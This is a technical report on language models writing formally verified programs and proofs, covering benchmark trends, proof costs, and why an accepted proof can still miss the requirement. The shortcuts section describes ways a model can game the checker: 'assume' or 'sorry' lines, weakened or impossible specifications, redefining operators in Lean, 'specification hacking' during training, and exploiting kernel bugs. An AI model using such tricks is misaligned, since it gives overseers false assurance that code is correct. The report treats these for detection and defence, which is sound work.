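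Provers that can refute false statements offer a partial remedy. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports a rate of 96.8% on VERINA for the company's system Aristotle, counting both proofs and refutations. Of the 189 statements, Aristotle proved 160 (85%) and showed 23 to be false. If those 23 are false, no prover could prove more than 166, and Aristotle proved 96% of those.

Yet Sosso and colleagues, who tested Aristotle and seven other provers on their own adaptation of VERINA, found only six faulty entries. Aristotle proved 132 of the other 183. The two tests may have used different versions of the benchmark and the prover, and different setups. Still, two tests of the same product differed this much, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

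### Separating the language from the task

In the vericoding results, models succeeded much more often in Dafny than in Lean, but the tasks in each language came from different mixtures of sources, and the specifications often differed even when the underlying problem was the same. Of the problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming exercises, at least one model solved 93% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean. The Lean versions came from CLEVER, and half of them had faulty references. These faults can't explain the whole gap, since a later agent proved programs against 65% of the same references, but because of them we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the language.

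Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to remove this ambiguity. Its specifications match across Dafny, Verus and Lean, so easier problems in one language can't explain a difference in the results. Gemini-3 Flash still solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, which means its success rate in Lean was about a fifth of its rate in Dafny.

Success rates also depended on the task. In 2025, the best single model solved 67.5% of the vericoding tasks in Dafny, although it was older than Gemini-3 Flash and had fewer attempts. AlgoVeri's problems are harder because many require proving a fact about a whole data structure. For a search tree, it can be fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps neighbouring entries in order, and much harder to prove that inserting an entry keeps the entire tree balanced. Success was highest for sorting and basic data structures and fell towards zero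 for the hardest graph algorithms in every language. Gemini-3 Flash's lower rate on AlgoVeri is also partly due to stricter marking. Zhao and colleagues had a language model reject verified solutions that used a different algorithm from the one requested or got around the proof. Without this filter, Gemini-3 Flash's rate in Dafny would have been 55.8%.

Whether Verus or Lean is harder depends on the model. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds of repair, solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. GPT-OSS-120B, with ten separate runs of 15 rounds each, did better in Lean (14.3%) than in Verus (10.4%). Training is a plausible reason that a language's difficulty varies between models. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models learned Lean mainly from mathematics and had seen little program verification in it.

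Identical specifications can require different amounts of proof work. Whole numbers in Dafny have no size limit, whereas a Verus program normally uses machine integers, and the model must prove that no calculation exceeds their range. Part of the lower success rate in Verus therefore reflects the extra work of proving a stronger guarantee. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Lean, because Zhao and colleagues sometimes wrote specifications in a form unnatural for Lean to keep the three versions parallel.

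For the strongest models of autumn 2026, the gap between Verus and Lean had nearly disappeared on contest problems. Serbanuta and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for Verus proofs of the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, and it proved 49 with up to ten rounds of checking. Their Lean agents, using the same model, proved every theorem for the 47 of these problems that were also in their own set. Lean's low rates in earlier tests were therefore not a fixed property of proof assistants. The Lean agents had more tools and more chances to check their work, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean is now the easier language.

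### The same tests over time

Progress is easiest to see when both the test and the way it is attempted stay the same. On DafnyBench, Claude 3 Opus set the first record in June 2024 with 68%. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%, a like-for-like gain of 21 percentage points. Their often-quoted rise "from 68% to 96%" is larger because it compares one model in 2024 with the combined successes of nine in 2025. By June 2026, AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 92.7%.

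Comparing success rates without checking how many attempts each model had could also hide the progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro's one-attempt rate on DafnyBench in 2026 was 68.5%, almost the same as the 2024 record, but the 2024 model was able to see Dafny's errors and try again.

VERINA went from hard to fully resolved in little more than a year. The best proof rate in the 2025 evaluation was 20.1%. In December 2025, Shanker (2025) announced Harmonic's result in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. In October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) introduced EasyProver, which proved or refuted all 189 statements.

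Success rates on AlgoVeri's Lean tasks rose even faster. Gemini-3 Flash solved 7.8% of them in the original evaluation. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reported 62.3% in March, and in October EasyProver resolved all 77. Some of this rise may come from a change in the task. Sosso and colleagues note that on CLEVER, Goedel-Code-Prover received finished programs and only had to prove them correct. If the later systems also received finished programs on AlgoVeri, they had less to do than Gemini-3 Flash, which had to write the programs as well.

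VeriContest, published by Xie and colleagues in May 2026, provides the most detailed recent comparison and calls proofs a central bottleneck. Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported dividing the benchmark's problems into 1,325 theorems, all of which Claude Opus 5.5 proved. Each theorem was allowed three hours and 40 official checks, and none needed more than seven checks. The agents could consult proofs they had completed for other problems. In a second run without this help, a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, proved 1,146 of the theorems and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179.

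There is little sign that translating the problems into Lean made them easier. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's tests and had an agent review all or a sample of each remaining group. They found none that was wrong or weakened. Their Verus experiment is also closer to the original protocol. GPT-5.5 had proved 48.5% of a representative sample in ten rounds, and Opus 5.5, with the same limit, proved 98% of the problems with the longest proofs. The reference Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 might have had the advantage of training on them, but no Lean proofs of these theorems had existed for a model to memorise.

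The improvement extends to small models. Serbanuta and colleagues asked nine models to prove the same ten theorems at five reasoning-effort settings, which control how long a model works on an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest setting and all ten at each of the four higher ones. GPT-6 Luna proved none at the two lowest settings and eight at the two highest, so even a score of zero may reflect the setting more than the model. Ten theorems are too few to rank the models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest setting also proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest.

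### How far the rates generalise

Low success rates have poorly predicted what models could prove a few months later. The way VeriContest was built already gave reason to doubt such predictions in May 2026. A coding agent running GPT-5.3-Codex helped build most of the benchmark, writing specifications, programs and proofs and repairing them until Verus accepted the result. Human experts stepped in when the agent had not finished after 20 minutes. So an earlier model, with repeated checks and some expert help, had already produced many of the proofs that GPT-5.5 failed to write in a single answer.

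Some low rates have no such explanation yet. AxDafny used up to 20 attempts per problem on LCB-Pro-Dafny and verified 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. These results date from June 2026, before the models that completed VeriContest, so they may also be out of date. Better models will still fail on impossible tasks, but most of the known impossible tasks in the benchmarks are due to mistakes by the people who wrote them.

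Models have exhausted these tests, but that is weak evidence that proving programs correct is a solved problem, because of how people chose the tasks. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed decimal arithmetic or certain complex data structures, such as priority queues, because Verus did not support them well. They also discarded any problem that the agent and then an expert could not verify within about 40 minutes. A perfect score on the remaining problems shows that models can handle tasks already known to be feasible in that time. Bursuc and colleagues also note that most of their tasks have solutions of under 100 lines.

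An agent at work would meet tasks that nobody had filtered in this way. EasyProver's results suggest how much harder such tasks could be. Its developers tested it on the older benchmarks and on a new, harder set of statements about code, and it left almost half of the new set unresolved. It proved 67% of the statements rated easy and 38% of those rated hard. The type of specification mattered even more. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases and 31% of those for explicit contracts, which state what a piece of code requires and guarantees. Its nearly perfect scores on VERINA, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects, were of little use for predicting this result.

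Memorisation is a weaker objection than it may seem. A model may remember an algorithm or even an invariant from the many LeetCode solutions online, but the Lean proofs for VeriContest were new. Aria also proved lemmas in a Lean project that had never been proved in Lean before. A model that depended on remembered proofs should have done worse on these than on the corresponding Rocq lemmas, but Aria did better at the first attempt, probably because the Lean project divided the same mathematics into smaller pieces.

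The perfect scores also leave out most of the work of writing specifications, because in every case the model started from a statement that someone else had already made precise. Sosso and colleagues' agents wrote defensible specifications for nearly all of CLEVER's problems, but those were short exercises described in a few lines. Serbanuta and colleagues, who verify commercial software as a business and have to write the specifications from scratch, say they don't yet know how much of their VeriContest result will carry over to that work.

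## Checking that the proof establishes what was wanted

An accepted proof shows that a program meets the specification in its file, given whatever the file assumes. The specification may still not be what anyone wanted, and the file may assume too much. Nearly all the success rates above count accepted proofs, so their value depends on how often an accepted proof falls short in one of these ways. A reader can find out by asking four questions in order:

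1. Did the checker accept a complete proof, without assumed steps?
2. Does the proof address the specification at all?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?
4. What else does the proof take for granted?

### Shortcuts to an accepted proof

Dafny rejected the first attempt at the largest-element function because it could not prove that no element exceeds *m*. A model can remove that error without finding the missing invariant, by adding one line at the end of the method:

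```
  assume forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= m;
```

The word `assume` makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. The postcondition then follows at once, and would still follow if the comparison were reversed and the method returned the smallest element.

Commands like this have legitimate uses, such as postponing part of a proof or describing code that the verifier can't analyse. In Dafny, `{:axiom}` marks a statement as true without proof, `{:verify false}` switches off checking for part of a file, and `{:extern}` declares external code. Verus has `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. Lean has `sorry` for an unfinished proof and `axiom` for a statement that the kernel accepts without proof.

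Fixed commands are easy to find. AxDafny, from Breen and colleagues, searches the text for them, and Xie and colleagues ran Verus with the `--no-cheating` option, which forbids them. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas, and unfinished lemmas show up in the same list.

A model can also change what it has to prove. It could delete an `ensures` line, which AxDafny's text checks catch, but adding a line can do as much damage. For example, a model could keep both `ensures` lines of the largest-element function and add `requires |xs| == 1`. Returning the first entry would then be provably correct, but the function would be useless for longer lists. Breen and colleagues therefore allow no change to the given specification when they score solutions on their own benchmark. A model might also leave the specification alone and rewrite a definition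 that the specification uses, so that "sorted", for instance, is true of every list. A text search would miss this, so AxDafny's second model has to catch it.

The same trick works in Lean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, used one line to redefine the plus sign as multiplication, after which Lean accepted a proof of "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel was right to accept it, since one times zero is zero. But the usual commands for inspecting a theorem reported no added axioms and still displayed "1 + 0 = 0". Someone could likewise redefine "≤" to hold between any two numbers, and then prove that the first entry of any list is its largest.

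A tool called comparator guards against a model changing the theorem it was asked to prove. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user supplies one file with the theorem, another with the proposed solution, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks the solution against the user's statement of the theorem.

When a model is trained on the checker's verdicts, the safeguards have to be part of the reward. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for `ensures true`, which any result satisfies, or for `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could get a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models with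 feedback from verifiers, calls exploiting weak specifications "specification hacking". Its author found this happening and switched to a harder, filtered set of training problems.

### Proofs with nothing to prove

A proof can be complete and honest and still have nothing to do with the task. Dafny should accept this version of the largest-element function:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
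  requires |xs| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

If a method has no `ensures` lines, Dafny checks only routine matters, such as whether the method terminates. The checker then accepts a vacuous proof, one that establishes little or nothing about the intended behaviour.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed that a verifier can accept a program without proving that it meets the intended specification. They rebuilt Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it and a compiler turns it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each problem in three sets of Python exercises and checked whether the ones Dafny accepted had any postconditions. A stricter check required at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate (a named condition, such as "*m* is the largest element of *xs*") defined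 in a separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, had a postcondition tied to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on HumanEval, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a named part of the specification.

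The prompt is probably the cause. Vempaty and colleagues copied its worked example exactly from Li and colleagues. The example is a method with no postcondition, followed by `expect` statements that give the right output for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so they work as tests and prove nothing about other inputs. Most of the code was still good, and 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame summarising such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, rather than the pipeline itself.

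Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a proof isn't necessarily vacuous just because it doesn't refer to the specification file. The finished largest-element function from the start of this report would fail their check because its two postconditions are written out in full instead of naming a predicate. The check would also pass a postcondition that named a predicate that is always true. The 1.9% therefore can't be read as the share of meaningful proofs. Stronger evidence is that almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny proved no general statement about their output. That figure comes from one model and one prompt, though, and other pipelines may do much better. In an early version of Vempaty and colleagues' own system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check.

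### Specifications that accept wrong answers

Suppose the specification of the largest-element function omits its first condition, that the result is in the list, and requires only that no element exceed the result. For the list [3, 7], this specification accepts 7, but also 8 and a million. The earlier function that adds up absolute values would then have a valid proof, although it never returns the right answer.

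Models sometimes write specifications that omit a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to belong to the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

Vempaty and colleagues looked for such failures in their own pipeline, which sends a program back for repair unless its proof refers to the specification file. They ran the fully verified programs for two sets of Rust problems against hidden tests. On the first set, a Rust version of a collection of basic exercises, 124 of 1,080 verified programs failed (11.48%). On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could the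 translation from Dafny to Rust, the test set-up or a time limit.

Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification, because a model may write the right program anyway. Finding these cases requires testing the specification itself on outputs known to be right or wrong. If the program should return the largest element of a list, a good specification accepts 7 for the list [3, 7] and rejects 3 and 8. A specification that doesn't require the result to be in the list also accepts 8, which exposes the error. Preconditions need similar tests with valid and invalid inputs, such as an empty list.

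Specifications are written for a verifier, so they must be translated before they can be run. "No element exceeds *m*", for example, has to become a loop that compares each element with *m*. Xie and colleagues built a tool for this, Post2Exe, while preparing VeriContest. They produced wrong outputs by running deliberately flawed versions of the correct programs and by altering correct outputs. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and 60 of those accepted wrong outputs. In one problem, the program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for each if the number was absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted [−9, −8].

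Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to the specifications of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 (41%) passed. Some of the others may have failed because Post2Exe could not translate them. Still, weak specifications seem to have been much more common in this pipeline than wrong programs, and neither Dafny nor the hidden tests would have detected the weak specifications.

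The source of the wrong outputs matters too. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took some of its wrong outputs from Codeforces, where competitors try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs. Tests from this source exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. In the paper's May 2026 comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of 581 problems, and the other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%. A language model judging the specifications was less reliable, missing 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

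A specification that passes tests may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues evaluated 13,716 Verus files in which models had written both the specification and the proof. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are far behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison of checking methods is useful. Verus accepted about half of the files, and tests on right and wrong outputs rejected 23.6% of those. For the files that passed the tests, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the generated specification and a reference specification implied each other, and succeeded for 63.2%.

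Two specifications can be equivalent even when an attempt to prove it fails, so the true share of good specifications could be higher than the measured share. The reference specification can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it were found equivalent to the repaired version.

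To measure what tests miss, Wang and colleagues altered correct specifications in known ways. The tests caught 334 of the 415 whose postconditions had become too weak, but none of the 72 that had become too strict. Suppose a program must return the position of the largest element in a list. For [7, 7], either position is right. But if the reference program always returns the first, the tests will list only first positions as correct, and a specification that wrongly requires the first position will pass. This kind of error won't let a wrong program through, but it will cause some acceptable programs to be rejected, which is a possible drawback of requiring proofs.

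Acceptance rates are a poor guide to which model writes better specifications. In the same study, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's files 24 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Maverick's, but there was no clear difference in how often their specifications matched the references.

A model that writes a specification after seeing the program may also copy the program's mistakes. If the code returns the smallest element by mistake, the model might specify that no element is less than the result, and the proof will succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs with the requirements in English. Most of the specifications they wrote did not verify against the faulty code. When one did, it was usually because the model had followed the code instead of the requirement, and less often because the specification was merely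 too weak to rule out the fault. Writing the specification first, without access to the program, should reduce this risk.

### Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

Wrong-output tests mainly check postconditions, but a precondition can also make a proof meaningless. If the largest-element function required a list to have both at least one entry and no entries, every program would meet the specification, because no list would satisfy the precondition. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a less obvious case from a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. A model received the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). Its Lean version made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim became provable.

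The simplest check is to find one input that satisfies all the assumptions. Wang and colleagues also used Verus to try to prove that a precondition was never true or that a postcondition was always true, which exposed only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files they examined. Specifications that place no constraint on the code therefore appear to be much rarer than ones that are too weak.

People make these mistakes too. In October 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 processor instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the published proofs and found complete, correct ones for 51. Of the other eleven instructions:

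- three had no theorem;
- six had theorems that depended on unfinished lemmas, and four of these also had the wrong specification, which described reading one byte where the instruction reads two or four;
- one had a theorem that assumed the same value was both 0 and 1, because of a copying error;
- one had a theorem that assumed away some valid inputs.

The last of these concealed a bug. The system crashed on some of the excluded inputs, and a standard set of processor tests exposed the fault. The copying error, by contrast, hid no bug, because the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone had corrected the error. An AI agent helped find it after being told to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable. Searching a large project for such problems this way takes fairly little effort.

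### What a proof takes for granted

Even a complete proof of the right specification depends on things outside the file, known as the trusted base. These include the checker, the compiler, the hardware and any description of the system that the proof uses in place of the system itself.

That description is a common weak point when a model verifies existing code. Suppose a company asks a model to verify a Python function that returns the largest element of a list, and the model rewrites it in Lean and proves the Lean version correct. The Python function might crash or return 0 when given an empty list, but the proof would not reveal this because it covers only the Lean function shown earlier, which can't receive an empty list.

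Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real system. One remedy is to translate the code into a description by fixed rules. A less demanding one, if the description can be run, is to run both it and the original program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

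The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, people working with AI found two bugs in Lean's kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one of them. A malicious program running inside Lean could exploit that one, but the bug did not affect comparator.

The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Anything follows from "False", so someone could have used the bug to prove, without `sorry`, that a function returning 0 for every list returns the list's largest element. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the public advisory of 2 August, gave a proof of "0 = 1" that Lean accepted under its strictest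 settings and reported as depending on no axioms.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length an explanation of the fault by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator. When the kernel processes certain nested data types, it generates an auxiliary type. If a data type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A malformed expression could therefore lead to a proof of "False". Lean's front end normally catches such expressions, but a program that runs during the build can send definitions straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

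According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator did not protect against this bug unless the user also ran an independent kernel. The main independent kernel, nanoda, did not share the bug, but the false disproof had passed a week-old version of it. That version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed, that made it wrongly accept the same expression Lean's kernel failed to check. Brossard concluded that independent checking had not been enough. De Moura concluded that it still works, because it took two separate bugs for the disproof to pass both kernels, but that users need current versions of both.

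Using another checker helps only if its code is independent of the official kernel's. The checker lean4lean shared the fault because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. The number of checkers is growing, though. In November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena was testing more than a dozen side by side, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and C#.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in the function that extracts a substring, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A fault in the software that runs Lean programs can undermine a verified program without affecting its proof, as happened with lean-zip, the AI-written compression library discussed in kirancodes.me's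 *who watches the watchers*.

These bugs matter to the case for requiring proofs from an AI, which assumes that no proposer can get an invalid proof past the checker. A capable model under pressure to have its proofs accepted is also good at finding faults in the checker, and de Moura said of the Collatz episode, "This is going to keep happening." Quick repairs limit the damage for a mathematical result, which people can withdraw, but they would help less if the accepted proof had already been used to authorise something irreversible.

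### Reading machine-written Lean

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Lean blog Xena, lists questions to ask about machine-written proofs. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem people care about. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

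In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the papers "came with Lean proofs" could easily have assumed that the main theorem was among the things proved.

Checking the statement can be a large job. A reader would need to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what the company Axiom proved when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that the statement isn't accidentally too strong, since a false statement should have no proof,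 but it is weaker evidence that the statement isn't accidentally too easy to prove.

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, which can also be hard to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. Checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which few readers have at home.

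### How much is left to trust

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) bases a general criticism on these difficulties. People don't need to read the proofs, but they do have to examine the definitions, the model of the system and the prover, which are the hard parts. A failed test gives them a concrete bug report that they can confirm, whereas a proof is a claim about every possible case, so an error in any trusted part can invalidate it.

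Keles also thinks that AI has weakened an informal safeguard. When verification took experts years, their reputations and their colleagues' scrutiny gave readers some reason to assume that the theorems were worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than colleagues can scrutinize. Keles is still optimistic about verification but wants people to say which properties of a system they have verified instead of calling the system verified.

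The reply is that the part that must still be trusted is much smaller than the original program. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the record of HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its verified source produces about 135,000 lines of low-level code, alongside 1,800 unverified lines. In nine years, its developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users found bugs in the unverified lines more often. Reviewers could therefore focus on a small part of the library, although they still had to trust the verifier and the compilers.

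HACL\* is strong evidence for what careful verification can achieve, but researchers wrote its specifications over many years, and large projects then tested the code on many kinds of machine. Specifications that a model writes in minutes lack that history, and the error rates found by Wang and by Agarwal and their colleagues suggest that they need their own tests. Such tests exist and take fairly little effort. Post2Exe found 60 faults in specifications intended as references for a benchmark, which supports the view that people can check what proofs leave unverified by machine as well as by reading.

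The size of that surface depends on the task. For the largest-element function, someone has to read three lines of specification instead of a loop, which saves little effort. For a cryptographic algorithm, they can read a short mathematical definition instead of thousands of lines of optimised code. A web page's layout is at the other extreme because, as Keles points out, no formula defines what makes a user interface right. Verification reduces what people have to trust when a requirement is much simpler to state than to implement, and reading and testing the statement then becomes a large part of the remaining work.

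## Measuring the extra effort for a single program

To measure how much a proof adds to the cost of a program, an experimenter has to give one model the same task twice, once with a proof and once without, and judge both programs by the same test. Few studies do this. Most researchers who publish costs start from a finished program and measure only the proving, so a reader has to piece the comparison together from separate results. For small programs, these results suggest roughly that a proof often costs about a dollar with models from 2026.

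### What to hold fixed and what to count

The easiest condition to break is that both programs must face the same test of correctness. Suppose a model writes the largest-element function in Python and succeeds if it passes ten hidden tests, then writes it in Dafny and succeeds if Dafny accepts the file. These standards are different, and neither includes the other, because the tests may miss a bug and the Dafny specification may be too weak to rule one out. A fair experimenter runs the hidden tests on both programs and requires an accepted proof only from the Dafny version.

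Verified programs can be too slow to use, as AxDafny's were on many contest problems, so running time also has to be part of the task. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) told every system which algorithm or running time they expected and counted only the solutions that met this requirement.

An experimenter should then record, for both versions:

- the tokens the model reads and writes, and their price;
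- the number of attempts, including failed ones;
- the time the checker takes;
- the elapsed time until a result arrives;
- the lines of proof for each line of code;
- the minutes people spend writing, reading or helping;
- the speed of the finished program.

Money is a convenient unit for measuring the model's work because different kinds of token have different prices. In Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER, Claude and GPT-5.4 typically read between 0.6 and 1.7 million tokens per attempt and wrote only 7,000 to 28,000. Most of the tokens they read came from a cache, and providers usually charge less for cached tokens.

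Checking proofs took a small part of the total time. When the Claude and GPT-5.4 agents were proving, all their tools together, including Lean, took 20% of the elapsed time. The models' own computation took most of the rest, so a faster checker would have saved little time.

### Cost per success and the overhead factor

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeed. Then *N* attempts cost *Nc* and produce *Np* successes, so

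cost per success = *c* / *p*.

The overhead factor is this cost for verified code divided by the same cost for unverified code:

overhead factor = (*c*ᵥ / *p*ᵥ) ÷ (*c*ᵤ / *p*ᵤ) = (*c*ᵥ / *c*ᵤ) × (*p*ᵤ / *p*ᵥ),

where *v* stands for verified and *u* for unverified.

If an unverified attempt costs 1 unit and is right 90% of the time, the cost per success is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 units. If verified attempts cost 8 units each and the checker accepts 40% of them, the cost per success is 8 / 0.4, or 20 units. The overhead factor is 20 / 1.11, or about 18.

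The second form of the equation separates the two causes of the extra effort. Each verified attempt takes 8 times as much effort as an unverified one, and a success takes 2.25 times as many attempts. A prover that raised the acceptance rate to 80% would halve the overall factor from 18 to 9. Even a prover that never failed would leave it at 7.2, and reducing it further would require attempts that take less effort.

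The formula works for any definition of an attempt, as long as *c* and *p* use the same one. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives figures for tasks in Verus. Taking 100 samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $8.04 per task and solved 46% of the tasks, which is about $17.50 per solved task. A small open model trained on Verus proofs, with five rounds of debugging, cost $0.61 per task and solved 49%, or about $1.24 per solved task. The first system cost about 14 times as much per solved task as the second, so an overhead factor depends on the system used as much as on the work of proving.

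The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) had models write C programs with formal annotations for 164 exercises. The verifier accepted 75.6% of Gemini's programs, but only 77 programs, or 47%, met a stricter standard that also considered the original requirement. For the same spending, the cost per success is therefore 1.6 times as high under the stricter standard.

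### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula gives a correct average for attempts already made. It is much less reliable for predicting what more attempts would achieve.

Suppose again that the checker accepts 40% of verified attempts. If every task has a 40% chance on each try, independently, all five tries fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so five tries solve about 92% of the tasks. Suppose instead that half the tasks have an 80% chance on each try and the other half are never solved. A single try still solves 40% of the tasks, but five tries solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of all tasks.

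The effort per success also differs between the two cases. Suppose the model stops at its first success or after five tries, and each try takes 8 units of effort. If all tasks are alike, a success takes 20 units, as before. In the divided case, a solvable task takes about 10 units and an unsolvable one always takes 40, for an average of 25 per task. The model solves only half the tasks, so each success takes 50 units. The unverified effort is still 1.11 units, so the overhead factor rises from 18 to 45, although the success rate of a single try has not changed.

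Real tasks look more like the divided case. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) gave several systems a budget of up to $30 for each of 427 Lean problems from CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a simple prove-and-retry agent, both using GPT-5.6 Terra, solved few additional problems after about $5 per problem. A $5 limit would have kept most of their successes and avoided much of the spending on problems they failed to solve.

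Failed runs can use most of the tokens when an agent keeps going instead of giving up. Sosso and colleagues also tested the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a limit of four hours per attempt. Its successful attempts used 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens. On the harder stages, between 15% and 27% of its runs failed, and each failure used 17 to 20 million tokens. Even assuming the lowest failure rate, the fewest tokens per failure and the most per success, failures used more than half of all the tokens.

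The last few successes also cost much more than the average one. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on functions from real systems, Claude Opus 4.5 cost 2.4 times as much per task as Sonnet 4.5 and solved 94% of the tasks instead of 81%. Its average cost per success was about twice Sonnet's. But solving the extra 13% of tasks added 1.4 times Sonnet's cost to every task, so each additional success cost nearly nine times as much as an average Sonnet success. The overhead therefore depends heavily on whether someone needs only the easy proofs or nearly all of them.

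### What a proof costs on small tasks

Sosso and colleagues come closest to a complete list of costs, because the same agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, wrote the specifications, programs and proofs. Writing a specification or a program had a median cost of $0.25 and a median time of 83 seconds. Writing a proof had a median cost of $1.17 and a median time of 6.7 minutes. Slow attempts raised the mean cost of a proof to $2.26, and an attempt that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11.

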